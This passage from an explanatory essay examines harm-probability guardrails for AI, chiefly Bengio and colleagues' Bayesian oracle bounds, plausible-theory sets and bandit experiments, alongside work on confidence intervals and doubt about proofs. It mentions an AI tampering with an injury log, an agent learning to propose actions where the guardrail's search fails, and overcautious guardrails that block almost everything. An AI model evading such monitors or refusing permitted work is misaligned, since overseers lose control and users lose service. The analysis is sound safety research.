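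The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues includes a stricter version, which uses the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation. For the robot, this would be 20%, because an injury also involves a bump. If the estimate is instead an average over interpretations, a worrying one raises it only in proportion to its probability.

Neither version helps if the designers pick the wrong event. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call that choice a very difficult normative question, which they do not resolve.

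### The guardrail rule

To measure how much risk an answer would add, the guardrail uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Both probabilities come from Q and treat the release as an intervention, not as evidence. This matters because a system that mostly releases harmless answers could otherwise take the fact of a release as a sign that the answer was harmless.

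Log-odds measure how much the odds are multiplied, so the same difference can correspond to very different amounts of added risk:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 |

With α set to 1, the guardrail would withhold the first two answers and release the third, even though the third adds the most risk in percentage points. The rule is strict about rare disasters and fairly lenient in situations that are already dangerous. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. If a doctor asks whether two drugs interact, refusing to answer could cause harm, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

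A limit on each answer doesn't automatically limit the total risk. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.5 and their effects add up, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%, even though every answer passed the check. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment. They acknowledge that keeping each answer below α doesn't guarantee that the deployment stays below this threshold, so developers would have to show separately that it does.

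### Why an average is not an upper limit

Even if Q matched P_n exactly, the true risk could be higher than the estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm probabilities gives each member an equal vote. This works well if the majority agrees with the member who is right, but that member may be outvoted. If nine members put the risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 64%, the average is 7.3%. A manager who tolerates a risk of 10% would go ahead, even though the true risk is 64% if the tenth member is right.

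With a uniform prior and after 1,000 clean steps, the engineer estimates the risk at 9.1%, but her posterior also gives a 39% probability that the true risk is higher. Her estimate averages over theories on which the robot is safer and theories on which it is more dangerous. This makes it useful for predicting harm across many such robots, but it gives no assurance about this one.

Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail of this kind in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward that is too high causes an explosion, which ends the game. The guardrail blocks any option whose posterior predictive probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, it prevented all explosions when the threshold was low, but explosions were frequent at higher thresholds. Averaging over theories was one cause, but a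 guardrail given the true theory also allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% risk per game.

The system could instead act on the highest estimate of risk from any of its theories. Since one of the theories is right, the true risk can't exceed that estimate. But a large set of theories will usually include one that rates almost any action as dangerous, so a robot following this rule would never leave its charging point. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most cautious theory that is still plausible given the data, which requires a threshold for when a theory is improbable enough to ignore.

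## Can a posterior be turned into a bound on the true probability of harm?

A posterior can be turned into a bound on the true risk if the true theory is among those the system considers, but the bound is often far above that risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and colleagues released in August 2024 and published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, proves that the estimate from the most cautious plausible theory is at least as high as the true risk. The proofs assume a Bayesian oracle, a system that can compute the exact posterior and the probability of harm under each theory. The true risk is the probability of H under the true theory, so it is 64% if the robot has the shared fault and 1% if its sensors fail independently.

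### Independent data

The simpler result, Proposition 3.1 of Bengio and colleagues, covers observations that are independent and all follow the same distribution, like the robot's test steps under either of the engineer's two theories. It assumes that there are countably many theories (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), that no two make the same predictions, and that the true one has a prior above zero. With probability 1, the posterior of the true theory then converges to 1, so from some number of observations *N* onward, the true theory always has the highest posterior.

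The proof uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. If the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, Doob's theorem implies that the posterior converges to it with probability 1. Any exceptions must therefore have a total prior of zero, so a theory with a prior above zero can't be one of them.

For Proposition 3.3, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the highest product. Call this the cautious theory. After *N* observations, two inequalities hold:

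posterior(true) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true)

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one because the cautious theory has the highest product of posterior and risk. Dividing both ends by posterior(true) shows that the true risk is at most the risk under the cautious theory.

After 50 clean steps, the engineer's product is about 8% for the shared-fault theory (13% × 64%) and 0.9% for the independent-failure theory (87% × 1%). The shared-fault theory has the larger product, so it is the cautious theory and the limit is 64%. After 276 clean steps, the shared-fault product drops below the independent-failure product, and the limit falls to 1%.

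But if the fault is real, the robot still has a 6% chance of getting through 276 steps without a joint failure. The engineer would then have a limit of 1% when the true risk is 64%. More testing would eventually correct this, because a single joint failure multiplies the odds of the shared fault by about 100. However, *N* depends on which theory is true and on luck, and the proposition gives no way to calculate it, so she can never tell whether she has reached it.

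### Dependent data

Observations in a warehouse are rarely independent. Dust can hang in the air for many steps, and what a robot observes depends on where it went. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results without assuming independence. These results also hold when different theories make the same predictions.

The proofs follow a single quantity, the inverse of the true theory's posterior:

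*W* = 1 / P(true theory | data so far)

Nobody can calculate *W* in practice, because nobody knows which theory is true, but it is possible to prove how it behaves. Let P_true(*z*) be the true theory's probability for the next observation *z*, and let P_avg(*z*) be the average of all the theories' probabilities for *z*, weighted by their posteriors. When *z* arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by P_true(*z*)/P_avg(*z*), so it multiplies *W* by P_avg(*z*)/P_true(*z*). The average of the new *W* weights each possible *z* by its true probability:

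Σ P_true(*z*) × *W* × P_avg(*z*)/P_true(*z*) = *W* × Σ P_avg(*z*) ≤ *W*

P_true(*z*) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1, so *W* never rises on average. This makes *W* a supermartingale, like the certificates for the robot's Markov chain.

Suppose the shared fault is real and the engineer gives it a prior of 20%, so *W* starts at 5. The next step has a 99% chance of being clean, which would lower the posterior to 19.8% and raise *W* to 5.04. There is a 1% chance that both sensors fail, which would raise the posterior to 96% and lower *W* to 1.04. The expected value of *W* after the step is therefore still 5.

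Ville's inequality, used earlier to derive limits on harm from certificates, also applies to *W*. Since *W* starts at 1/prior, the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δ × prior) is at most δ. This gives Proposition 4.2, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

With δ = 5%, the real fault's posterior has at least a 95% chance of staying at or above 1% forever. If the robot began with 320 clean steps, the posterior would first fall below 1% at the 320th, and a real fault allows such a run with a probability of about 4%. Longer clean runs after a joint failure could also push it below 1%, but the total probability that it ever falls that low is at most 5%. Since the guarantee covers every step, the engineer can check the posterior after each one and stop testing whenever she likes.

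Bengio and colleagues show that the lower bound of δ times the prior can't be improved in general. They construct a case in which the posterior has a probability δ of falling almost exactly to that bound and staying there.

A first limit on harm, Proposition 4.3, follows quickly. The true risk equals the true theory's product of posterior and harm, divided by its posterior. That product is no higher than the highest product of any theory, and the posterior is at least δ times the prior. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ:

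true risk ≤ highest product / (δ × prior of the true theory)

For the robot after 50 clean steps, this is about 8% divided by 1%, or more than 800%, which is no limit at all.

### The set of plausible theories

A better limit comes from discarding implausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the log-odds threshold of the 2026 guardrail, which uses the same letter.) If three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps the one at 9%, because 9% is more than 0.05 × 99%. It drops the one at 1%, because 1% is less than 0.05 × 100%. The set of kept theories is always finite, even if the system considers infinitely many.

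The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, Proposition 4.2 ensures that the true theory probably never leaves the set. Bengio and colleagues conclude, in Proposition 4.5, that with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action:

true risk ≤ highest risk under any theory in the set

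With δ = 5% and a smallest prior of 20%, the engineer needs an α below 1%, so she might choose 0.9%. The shared-fault theory then stays in the set for 329 clean steps, which keeps the limit at 64%. After the 329th step, her average over the two theories is 1.6%. After one more clean step, the shared-fault theory drops out and the limit falls to 1%.

Using the highest risk also helps with a problem that averages can't solve. Suppose the robot is trained on data from an accident log. Under one theory, H means that someone got hurt, and under another, that the log recorded an injury. While the log works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can change their relative odds. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the log first fails. If the theory about real injuries also counts tampering with the log as harmful,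 the guardrail can block the first attempt, even if that theory has a much lower posterior than the other.

### The conditions and their price

Proposition 4.5 needs realisability, a countable collection of theories and an α below δ times the true theory's prior. The engineer's uniform prior over every failure rate between 0 and 1 breaks the second condition and gives each individual rate a prior of zero. She could instead consider 1,024 evenly spaced rates with equal priors. With δ = 0.05, α must then be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory with a posterior of 1 in 20,000 could set the limit for every action.

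For the same theories, the limit in Proposition 4.3 is 20,480 times the highest product. Even if one theory had almost all of the posterior, the probability of harm under that theory would have to be below about 1 in 2 million to give a limit of 1%.

The largest permissible α is much smaller under the prior proposed for Scientist AI, which favours simple theories. Each extra bit in the true theory's description halves it. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, α has to be below roughly 4 × 10^−32, and a theory of something as complicated as a warehouse would surely take far more than 100 bits.

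*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on a forum, accepts the proofs and focuses on realisability, the condition that the true theory is among those the system considers. It argues that checking this condition means checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is the problem the limit was supposed to solve. If the true theory is missing, the propositions provide no weaker guarantee.

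### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the propositions in the game with ten options and a risk of explosion. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of game a bandit and call its options arms. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and each feature either adds 1 to the average reward of every arm that has it or adds nothing. The agent doesn't know which features count, so it starts with 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Random noise makes each reward higher or lower than the arm's average.

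The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a level close to the best arm's average reward. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. A game also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm. The team compared guardrails based on Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 with the two earlier ones, one of which uses the average over theories and the other the true theory.

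| Guardrail | Figure for the risk | Explosions and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Risk under the true theory | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all theories | No explosions at low thresholds, many at higher ones; usually less reward than "cheating" |
| Proposition 3.3 | Risk under the theory with the highest product | Few explosions, little reward |
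| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Highest risk in a large set of theories | Few explosions, little reward, even at higher thresholds |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Highest risk in a very small set | Many explosions; more reward, until early explosions cut too many games short |

The Proposition 3.3 guardrail has no guarantee here, because the agent's choices affect its data and some of the 1,024 possibilities make identical predictions, but it was still very cautious. At intermediate values of α, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. So in this game, the guardrail with a proof had no clear advantage over the average, except at settings where it blocked almost everything.

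To see how tight the limit is, Bengio and colleagues also ran 10,000 games in which the agent picked arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions. Proposition 4.5 guarantees that the limit is at least as high as the true risk with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001, but at larger values of α the limit was still high enough far more often than the proposition guarantees.

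This good record came mostly from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually made the limit too low. A guardrail can be right about most actions and still fail on the ones it is meant to block, so tests should count errors on dangerous actions separately.

The game is also an unusually favourable test, because the true theory is always one of the 1,024 and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

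### Overcaution

A guardrail that blocks almost everything is safe but useless, and more data may not make it block less. For example, one theory could be that the robot's sensors fail independently for the first 5,000 steps and then stop working. No record of the first 5,000 steps can count against this theory. If the theory's prior is high enough to keep it in the set, the guardrail will block the robot at step 5,001, however clean the record.

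Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They suggest using a mentor who shows the agent harmless behaviour, an approach their co-author Michael Cohen has since developed further. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, for some large *L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected total reward, suitably scaled, falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI system.

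They prove a limit on how often this happens. If γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and *w* is the prior of the true environment, the expected number of such steps over an unlimited run is at most:

*L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*)

For *L* = 100, γ = 0.99 and *w* = 1/1,024, this is about 69,000 steps. After that, the agent acts on its own except when it randomly calls on a mentor to learn. The true environment's prior enters only through its logarithm, which is about 7 here in magnitude, whereas Proposition 4.3 divides by the prior itself.

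The safety guarantee also differs, in that for any event a program can recognise, the agent will not be the first to cause it, provided *L* is large enough. Each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event doubles the *L* that the proof requires, and doubling *L* also doubles the limit on calls to the mentor. For a 100-bit program, *L* would have to be at least about 10^30, up to a constant factor, so the limit on calls would be finite but too large to be useful in practice.

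Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly as they define it, and that they have not tested an approximation. They add that the agent treats all novelty as dangerous, so it can't achieve anything good that no mentor could achieve. More adventurous mentors would help, if someone could establish that they were safe.

### The unknown prior of the true theory

To choose α, the designers need the prior of the true theory, but they need a guardrail because they don't know which theory is true. The idea of a set of plausible theories comes from earlier work on imitation, which had the same difficulty. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior, which they say "will have to be estimated".

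In that work, an AI system learns to copy a human demonstrator, and each theory is a model of how she acts. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and the rest of the time it asks her to choose. In a simulated example, she relays the restaurant preferences of three clients, who quit if the recommendations start to look wrong. The system considered about half a million models and used an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 490 times per run on average, or in 1.5% of steps, and no client quit.

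A tiny α was evidently practical in that example, but a harm guardrail would be a harder case. When the models in the example disagree, the system asks the demonstrator, and her answer helps to settle the disagreement. Blocking an action doesn't reveal what the action would have done.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, avoid choosing α by comparing each theory's posterior with its own prior and keeping the theory while the posterior is more than δ times the prior. For the true theory, the ratio of prior to posterior is *W* multiplied by a constant, and it starts at 1 whatever the prior. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever dropping the true theory is at most δ, and we don't need to know which theory is true.

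Comparing each theory with its own prior can shrink the set considerably. Suppose the engineer adds a theory in which a shared fault disables both sensors in only 0.1% of steps. She gives it a prior of 0.1% and lowers the prior of the original shared-fault theory by the same amount. To cover the new theory, α must be below 0.005%, which keeps the original shared-fault theory in the set for about 850 clean steps. If she compares each theory with its own prior instead, the original theory drops out after about 320 clean steps, and the limit falls from 64% to about 10%, the risk under the new theory.

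Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also allow a continuous range of theories, so the engineer can return to her uniform prior over all failure rates. She doesn't have to believe in this prior, since a bad prior loosens the limit but doesn't invalidate it. With δ = 5%, the limit on the next route's risk after 1,000 clean steps is 63%, compared with her average of 9.1%. She would need about 148,000 clean steps to bring the limit down to 1%, 15 times as many as the 9,900 that bring the average down to 1%.

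The method is much less useful when the theories can be about anything. If a false theory agrees with the true one on all the data so far but makes disaster certain on the next step, the two theories have the same ratio of prior to posterior. The method keeps the false theory, however contrived, for as long as it keeps the true one. A fixed α eventually excludes theories whose priors are low enough, so the designers' choice of α also determines how far-fetched a danger can be before the guardrail excludes it.

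The same technique is useful for models with fewer possibilities. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines a martingale with Ville's inequality to estimate ranges for the unknown probabilities in an MDP, and these ranges remain valid however long someone collects data.

### Finding the cautious theory

Even with a suitable α, the guardrail has to find the theory in the set that gives the highest risk for each action the agent proposes. The engineer has only two theories to compare, but a system with a theory for every computer program could not check them one by one. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

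Their proposed solution is amortised inference, which means training a neural network in advance so that it can answer quickly. The network would generate theories at random, with a setting that makes it concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to handle, so they hope to prove limits from partial theories, which resemble the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

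Neither idea comes with a proof yet. If the search misses the most alarming theory in the set, the limit may be too low, and the agent might learn to propose actions for which the search tends to fail. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more powerful computers would make the guardrail safer, because a neural network's estimates can converge to the true posterior with more computing power and no extra data. But computing power can't supply a true theory that the system never considered.

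When Bengio and colleagues released their results, a co-author wrote on a forum that getting the Bayesian oracle was probably the hard part. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety".

The 2026 design for Scientist AI, whose guardrail is based on the average P_n, has a less ambitious safety result. Bengio and colleagues state that this result is relative to P_n, not to the true distribution P*. They also exclude from it any harm caused by honest mistakes that the Predictor makes because it has too little data or computing power.

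## What separates a proved probability from an estimated one?

The warehouse engineers' answers, 1% and 9%, both follow from their assumptions by calculation, although the second looks like an estimate. Once the second engineer had chosen her theories and priors, Bayes' rule fixed her answer at 9.24%, and anyone can check that arithmetic as easily as her colleague's. The difference is that the 1% is relative to one model of the sensors, and the 9% to two models, weighted by her priors and data.

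A probability of harm can be proved or approximated, and in either case it can be relative to one fixed model or to a posterior over many models.

| | Relative to one fixed model | Relative to a posterior over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Proved** | Model checking: if the sensors fail independently, H has probability at most 1% | A proved limit on a posterior predictive probability: given her priors and 50 clean steps, it is at most 9.3% |
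| **Approximated** | Simulation: about 1% of 10,000 simulated routes end in harm | Scientist AI's estimate: a neural network's output, which may be above or below the exact 9.24% |

The simulation gives an estimate, usually between 0.8% and 1.2%, from a model that excludes dust. The proved limit of 9.3% takes dust into account. With only two theories, that limit can be calculated with arithmetic, but larger sets of theories need special methods.

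The two questions are easy to confuse because model checking and Scientist AI are in opposite corners of the table. Replacing model checking with Scientist AI gives up a proof and gains some alternative theories. A manager worried about dust needs the alternative theories in the right-hand column, while one worried about errors in a neural network needs the proofs in the top row. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows all four combinations, provided the approximations converge.

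### What is random in each claim

A probability describes something that could have turned out differently. For the robot, this could be the route, the theory or the test data.

| Claim | What is fixed | What could differ |
|---|---|---|
| H has probability at most 1% under the model | The model | What the sensors do on the route |
| H has probability 9%, given the data | The 50 clean test steps | Which theory is true, and what the sensors then do |
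| The sensors fail together in at most 0.3% of steps, with 95% confidence | The true failure rate | The test data |

The last claim comes from applying the Rule of Three to 1,000 steps without a failure. Its 95% is neither a probability of harm nor the probability that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

### Chance and credence

The philosopher David Lewis explained how the first two kinds of probability are related in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Credence is how strongly a reasonable person believes something, while chance is a feature of the world. A radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes about it and whether or not similar atoms exist. Chance also differs from frequency, since a fair coin can land heads in nine of ten tosses. Chance changes over time as well. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of H falls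 from about 1% at the start of the route to 0.4% after 60 clean steps.

Lewis connected chance and credence with a rule he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = *x*

Here C is a reasonable person's initial credence, A is an outcome, and X is the proposition that the chance of A is *x*. E is any other admissible evidence, meaning evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. Someone who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should therefore have a credence of 50% that it will. Learning that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses shouldn't change that credence if she remains certain, however stubbornly, that the coin is fair. A witness's report of how the toss came out is inadmissible, so it can change her credence even if she remains certain of the chance.

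Someone who is unsure of the chance has to average the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. In Lewis's example, a person has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 62%, although 62% is not one of the chances she considers possible. The engineer's 9% is a credence of the same kind.

Her colleague's theorem limits a chance if the model is right. The Principal Principle connects that limit to a decision. Under this principle, anyone who is certain of the model and has no inadmissible evidence should have a credence of at most 1% in H. A manager who isn't certain of the model can't adopt the limit directly and has to average, as Lewis does.

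Some philosophers object to the principle because they think that chances depend on the pattern of everything that ever happens. On this view, a million heads in a row could change the chance of heads, so being certain of the present chance rules out a future that this chance allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* describes amended principles that avoid the contradiction, and explains that the original still works very well for most particular local events, which would include a robot's route. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue separately that if degrees of belief are subjective and follow the principle, they can conflict with ordinary standards of what is reasonable.

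### What a confidence level means

Suppose the manager buys 1,000 robots, 900 of which have the shared fault, and tests each for 300 steps. On average, 43 faulty robots and 97 sound ones finish the test without their sensors failing together. The Rule of Three gives each of these robots a limit of 1% per step, with 95% confidence. That limit is too low for the faulty ones, whose sensors fail together in 1.01% of steps. The other robots get higher limits, which are correct.

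The procedure is wrong about 43 robots in 1,000, which is within the 5% it allows. But the manager will probably use only the 140 robots with clean records, and the procedure is wrong about 31% of those. For a robot with a clean record, she should therefore give the limit a 69% chance of being correct, even though the confidence level is 95%. Statisticians call the 69% a credible probability, and unlike the confidence level, it depends on how common the fault was to begin with.

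*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives a starker example. To estimate the average of a population, a researcher draws two values at random. If the first is larger, she reports that the average could be any number. Otherwise she reports an interval that contains no numbers. This is a valid procedure with a confidence level of 50%, because half of its intervals contain the true average. But anyone who sees one of these intervals knows for certain whether it contains the average.

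Morey and colleagues call it the "fundamental confidence fallacy" to treat the confidence level as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of the theory of confidence intervals, rejected that reading. They recount that he offered the intervals as a rule for behaviour that would limit the long-run error rate, not as a guide to belief. The fallacy is still common, and the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports it even among people with long experience.

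Readers can make the same mistake with Bayesian safety results. In the guardrail based on a set of plausible theories, the limit on harm holds with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is a confidence level, because it is taken over the data that the true theory might produce. With δ = 5%, the engineer's limit falls to 1% after 330 clean steps. By then her posterior for the shared fault is 0.9%, so her credence that the limit is correct is 99.1% rather than 95%.

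### What evidence could count against each number

The theorem is conditional, so no observation of the robot could refute it. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, Fisher (1935) made the general point that statements about probability can be entirely rigorous and still become uncertain when someone translates them into observations.

But observations can show that the theorem doesn't apply to this warehouse. If 5 of the first 100 routes ended in harm, the manager would have good reason to reject the model, because a record that bad has a probability of only about 1 in 300 under the model.

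No observation can refute the engineer's calculation of 9.24% either. But she offers the result as a forecast that doesn't assume any particular theory is true, so people can score it against what happens. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, and lower scores are better. If 9% of routes end in harm, always forecasting 9% gives an average score of 0.082, and always forecasting 1% gives 0.088.

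This score also improves when a forecaster distinguishes riskier routes from safer ones, which calibration alone does not measure. Suppose half the routes are dusty, with a 17% risk, and half are clean, with a 1% risk. A forecaster who gives each route its own risk scores 0.076, which is better than the 0.082 for answering 9% every time.

Scores are much less informative about rare disasters. On a route without harm, a forecast of one in a thousand scores a millionth and a forecast of one in a billion scores even less, so both are close to the perfect score of zero. If the true risk were one in a thousand, it would take 1,000 routes on average to see the first accident, which would show that the lower forecast was too optimistic. A system's good record on common events is some indirect evidence that its estimates of rare ones are sound.

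### Doubt about the argument

A probability of one in a billion is thus hard to test. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it is also hard to believe, even when it comes from an argument with no visible flaw. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors are fallible, so this is only the probability of a catastrophe if their argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the overall probability is:

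P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an engineer proves that a new robot has a one-in-a-billion risk of causing harm. The manager thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 10%. Her overall probability is:

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

This is about one in a thousand, a million times the proved figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the proved risk further would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. If the manager had a proved risk of 10^−40 and the same doubts, her estimate would still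 be about one in a thousand.

The engineer with two theories did this calculation for the first robot. If A means that the sensors fail independently, then P(X | A) is 1%, P(not A) is 13% and P(X | not A) is 64%, so her estimate of P(X) is 9%. The 1% that her colleague proved contributes less than one of those nine percentage points.

Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to be flawed by looking separately at its background theory, its model and its calculations. A machine-checked proof removes most of the doubt about the calculations. This is useful, since one survey they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. But the proof doesn't reduce doubt about the theory or the model. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood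 the physics involved, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Checking their calculations would not have revealed the omission.

The weak point in Ord and colleagues' argument is P(X | not A), the risk if the original argument is flawed. They acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to give it. In their example, both this risk and the probability of a flaw are one in a thousand, so the overall risk is about one in a million. The manager's guesses gave an overall risk of one in a thousand. The argument therefore doesn't supply a trustworthy replacement for the proved number, but it does show how sure she would have to be of the model. If the risk is 10% when the model is wrong, she must be more than 99.999% sure that the model is right to get the overall risk below one in a million.

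A flawed argument may also have a true conclusion. Physicists had calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year that an earlier collider on Long Island would turn the Earth into "strange matter". After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, even though people could only ever observe a world in which it had survived. Ord and colleagues rightly cite this as proof that serious flaws go unnoticed. But when the two researchers corrected the flaw, their limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year.

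One objection Ord and colleagues consider is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it. That is true of moderate probabilities, but a probability of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by much more. They also accept that some doubt will always remain, but point out that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If the manager had two independent models, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong with probability 0.01%, and her overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000. But multiplying the probabilities has the same weakness here as it did for the two sensors, because engineers with the same training may make the same mistake.

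Their formula also applies to Bayesian estimates. An estimate of one in a billion needs the same correction, for doubt about its theories and about the neural network that approximates the posterior. The correction matters little for the engineer's estimate of 9.24%, because that estimate isn't small. With the manager's guesses of 1% and 10%, it rises only to 9.25%.

### Which assumptions to check

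Defenders of proof can fairly reply that a proof shows exactly what someone has to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, but a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. A regulator can then challenge them one by one.

For the first robot, the manager can test the sensors' assumed failure rate and independence without waiting for an accident. If these assumptions are right, exactly one sensor should fail in about 20 of every 1,000 steps. Finding 40 such steps would show that at least one assumption is wrong. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend testing a risk model on smaller, more common mishaps.

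This kind of checking lowers the second term of the formula. If it reduced the manager's doubt about the new robot's model from 1% to 0.1%, her overall risk would fall from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. No tighter proof could reduce her risk that much. A neural network that outputs 9% has no comparable list of assumptions, because many of its assumptions are implicit in its training data.

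However, the most important assumption, that the sensors fail independently, is also the hardest to check. If a shared fault disabled both sensors in only 0.1% of steps, the manager would need nearly 3,000 steps without such a failure to rule it out with 95% confidence. A list of assumptions also helps only with the things it mentions. Reading that the sensors fail independently would prompt the manager to ask about dust, but not about falling pallets.

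Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup at any sign that the world model is inaccurate. This works if the signs come before the harm, for example if dust makes the sensors' readings noisy before it blinds them. If the first sign is that both sensors fail at once, the backup starts too late.

### The (1 − ε)^*n* correction

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues offer their own correction for model error. Suppose someone has proved that a system meets its specification for *n* steps under the world model, and there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. They conclude that "we should believe" the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

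The formula multiplies *n* probabilities that the model is right for one more step. It agrees with the formula of Ord and colleagues if any error in the model counts as a violation, so that P(X | not A) is 1. This assumption is pessimistic, but the manager then only has to put a limit on ε and doesn't have to guess how dangerous a wrong model would be.

With ε = 0.01%, the probability of meeting the specification is at least 99% over 100 steps, but this lower bound falls to 37% over 10,000. The theorem about the first robot allows a 1% risk even if the model is right, and adding this raises the limit for its 100-step route to about 2%. For the new robot, keeping the total near one in a billion over 100 steps would require an ε of about one in 100 billion, which no realistic amount of testing could establish.

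The formula is valid if "per step" means that ε limits the probability of an error in each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε only limits each step's overall probability of error, the formula can be too optimistic. For example, the model might be wrong in exactly one step of every 100-step route, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. Then ε is 1% and the model never gets a whole route right, but the formula gives a 37% probability that it does. The limit 1 − *n*ε is valid under either reading, and is 0 in this example. When *n*ε is small, the two limits are almost the same.

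The formula's lower limit can also be far below the true probability of being right. Dust tends to be either present or absent for a whole route. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong throughout the route and is otherwise right throughout, it has a 99% chance of being right for all 100 steps. The formula's 37% is still a valid lower limit, but a manager who relied on it would park a robot that might be good enough.

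Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting the damage from a wrong model by deploying a system only for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This keeps *n* small for each period, but the risk still adds up over many periods unless the checks in between can detect that the model has gone wrong.

The corrected figure is a credence, as the words "we should believe" suggest, because ε comes from someone's judgement of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues would also include uncertainty about the model in the world model itself, so that the proof accounts for it. For the robot, this means adding the dust theory, which moves the proof to the right-hand column of the first table. But Ord and colleagues observe that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed. A proof that covers both of the engineer's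 theories still leaves out the probability that neither is true.

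## What does a proof still guarantee when the world model is learned from data?

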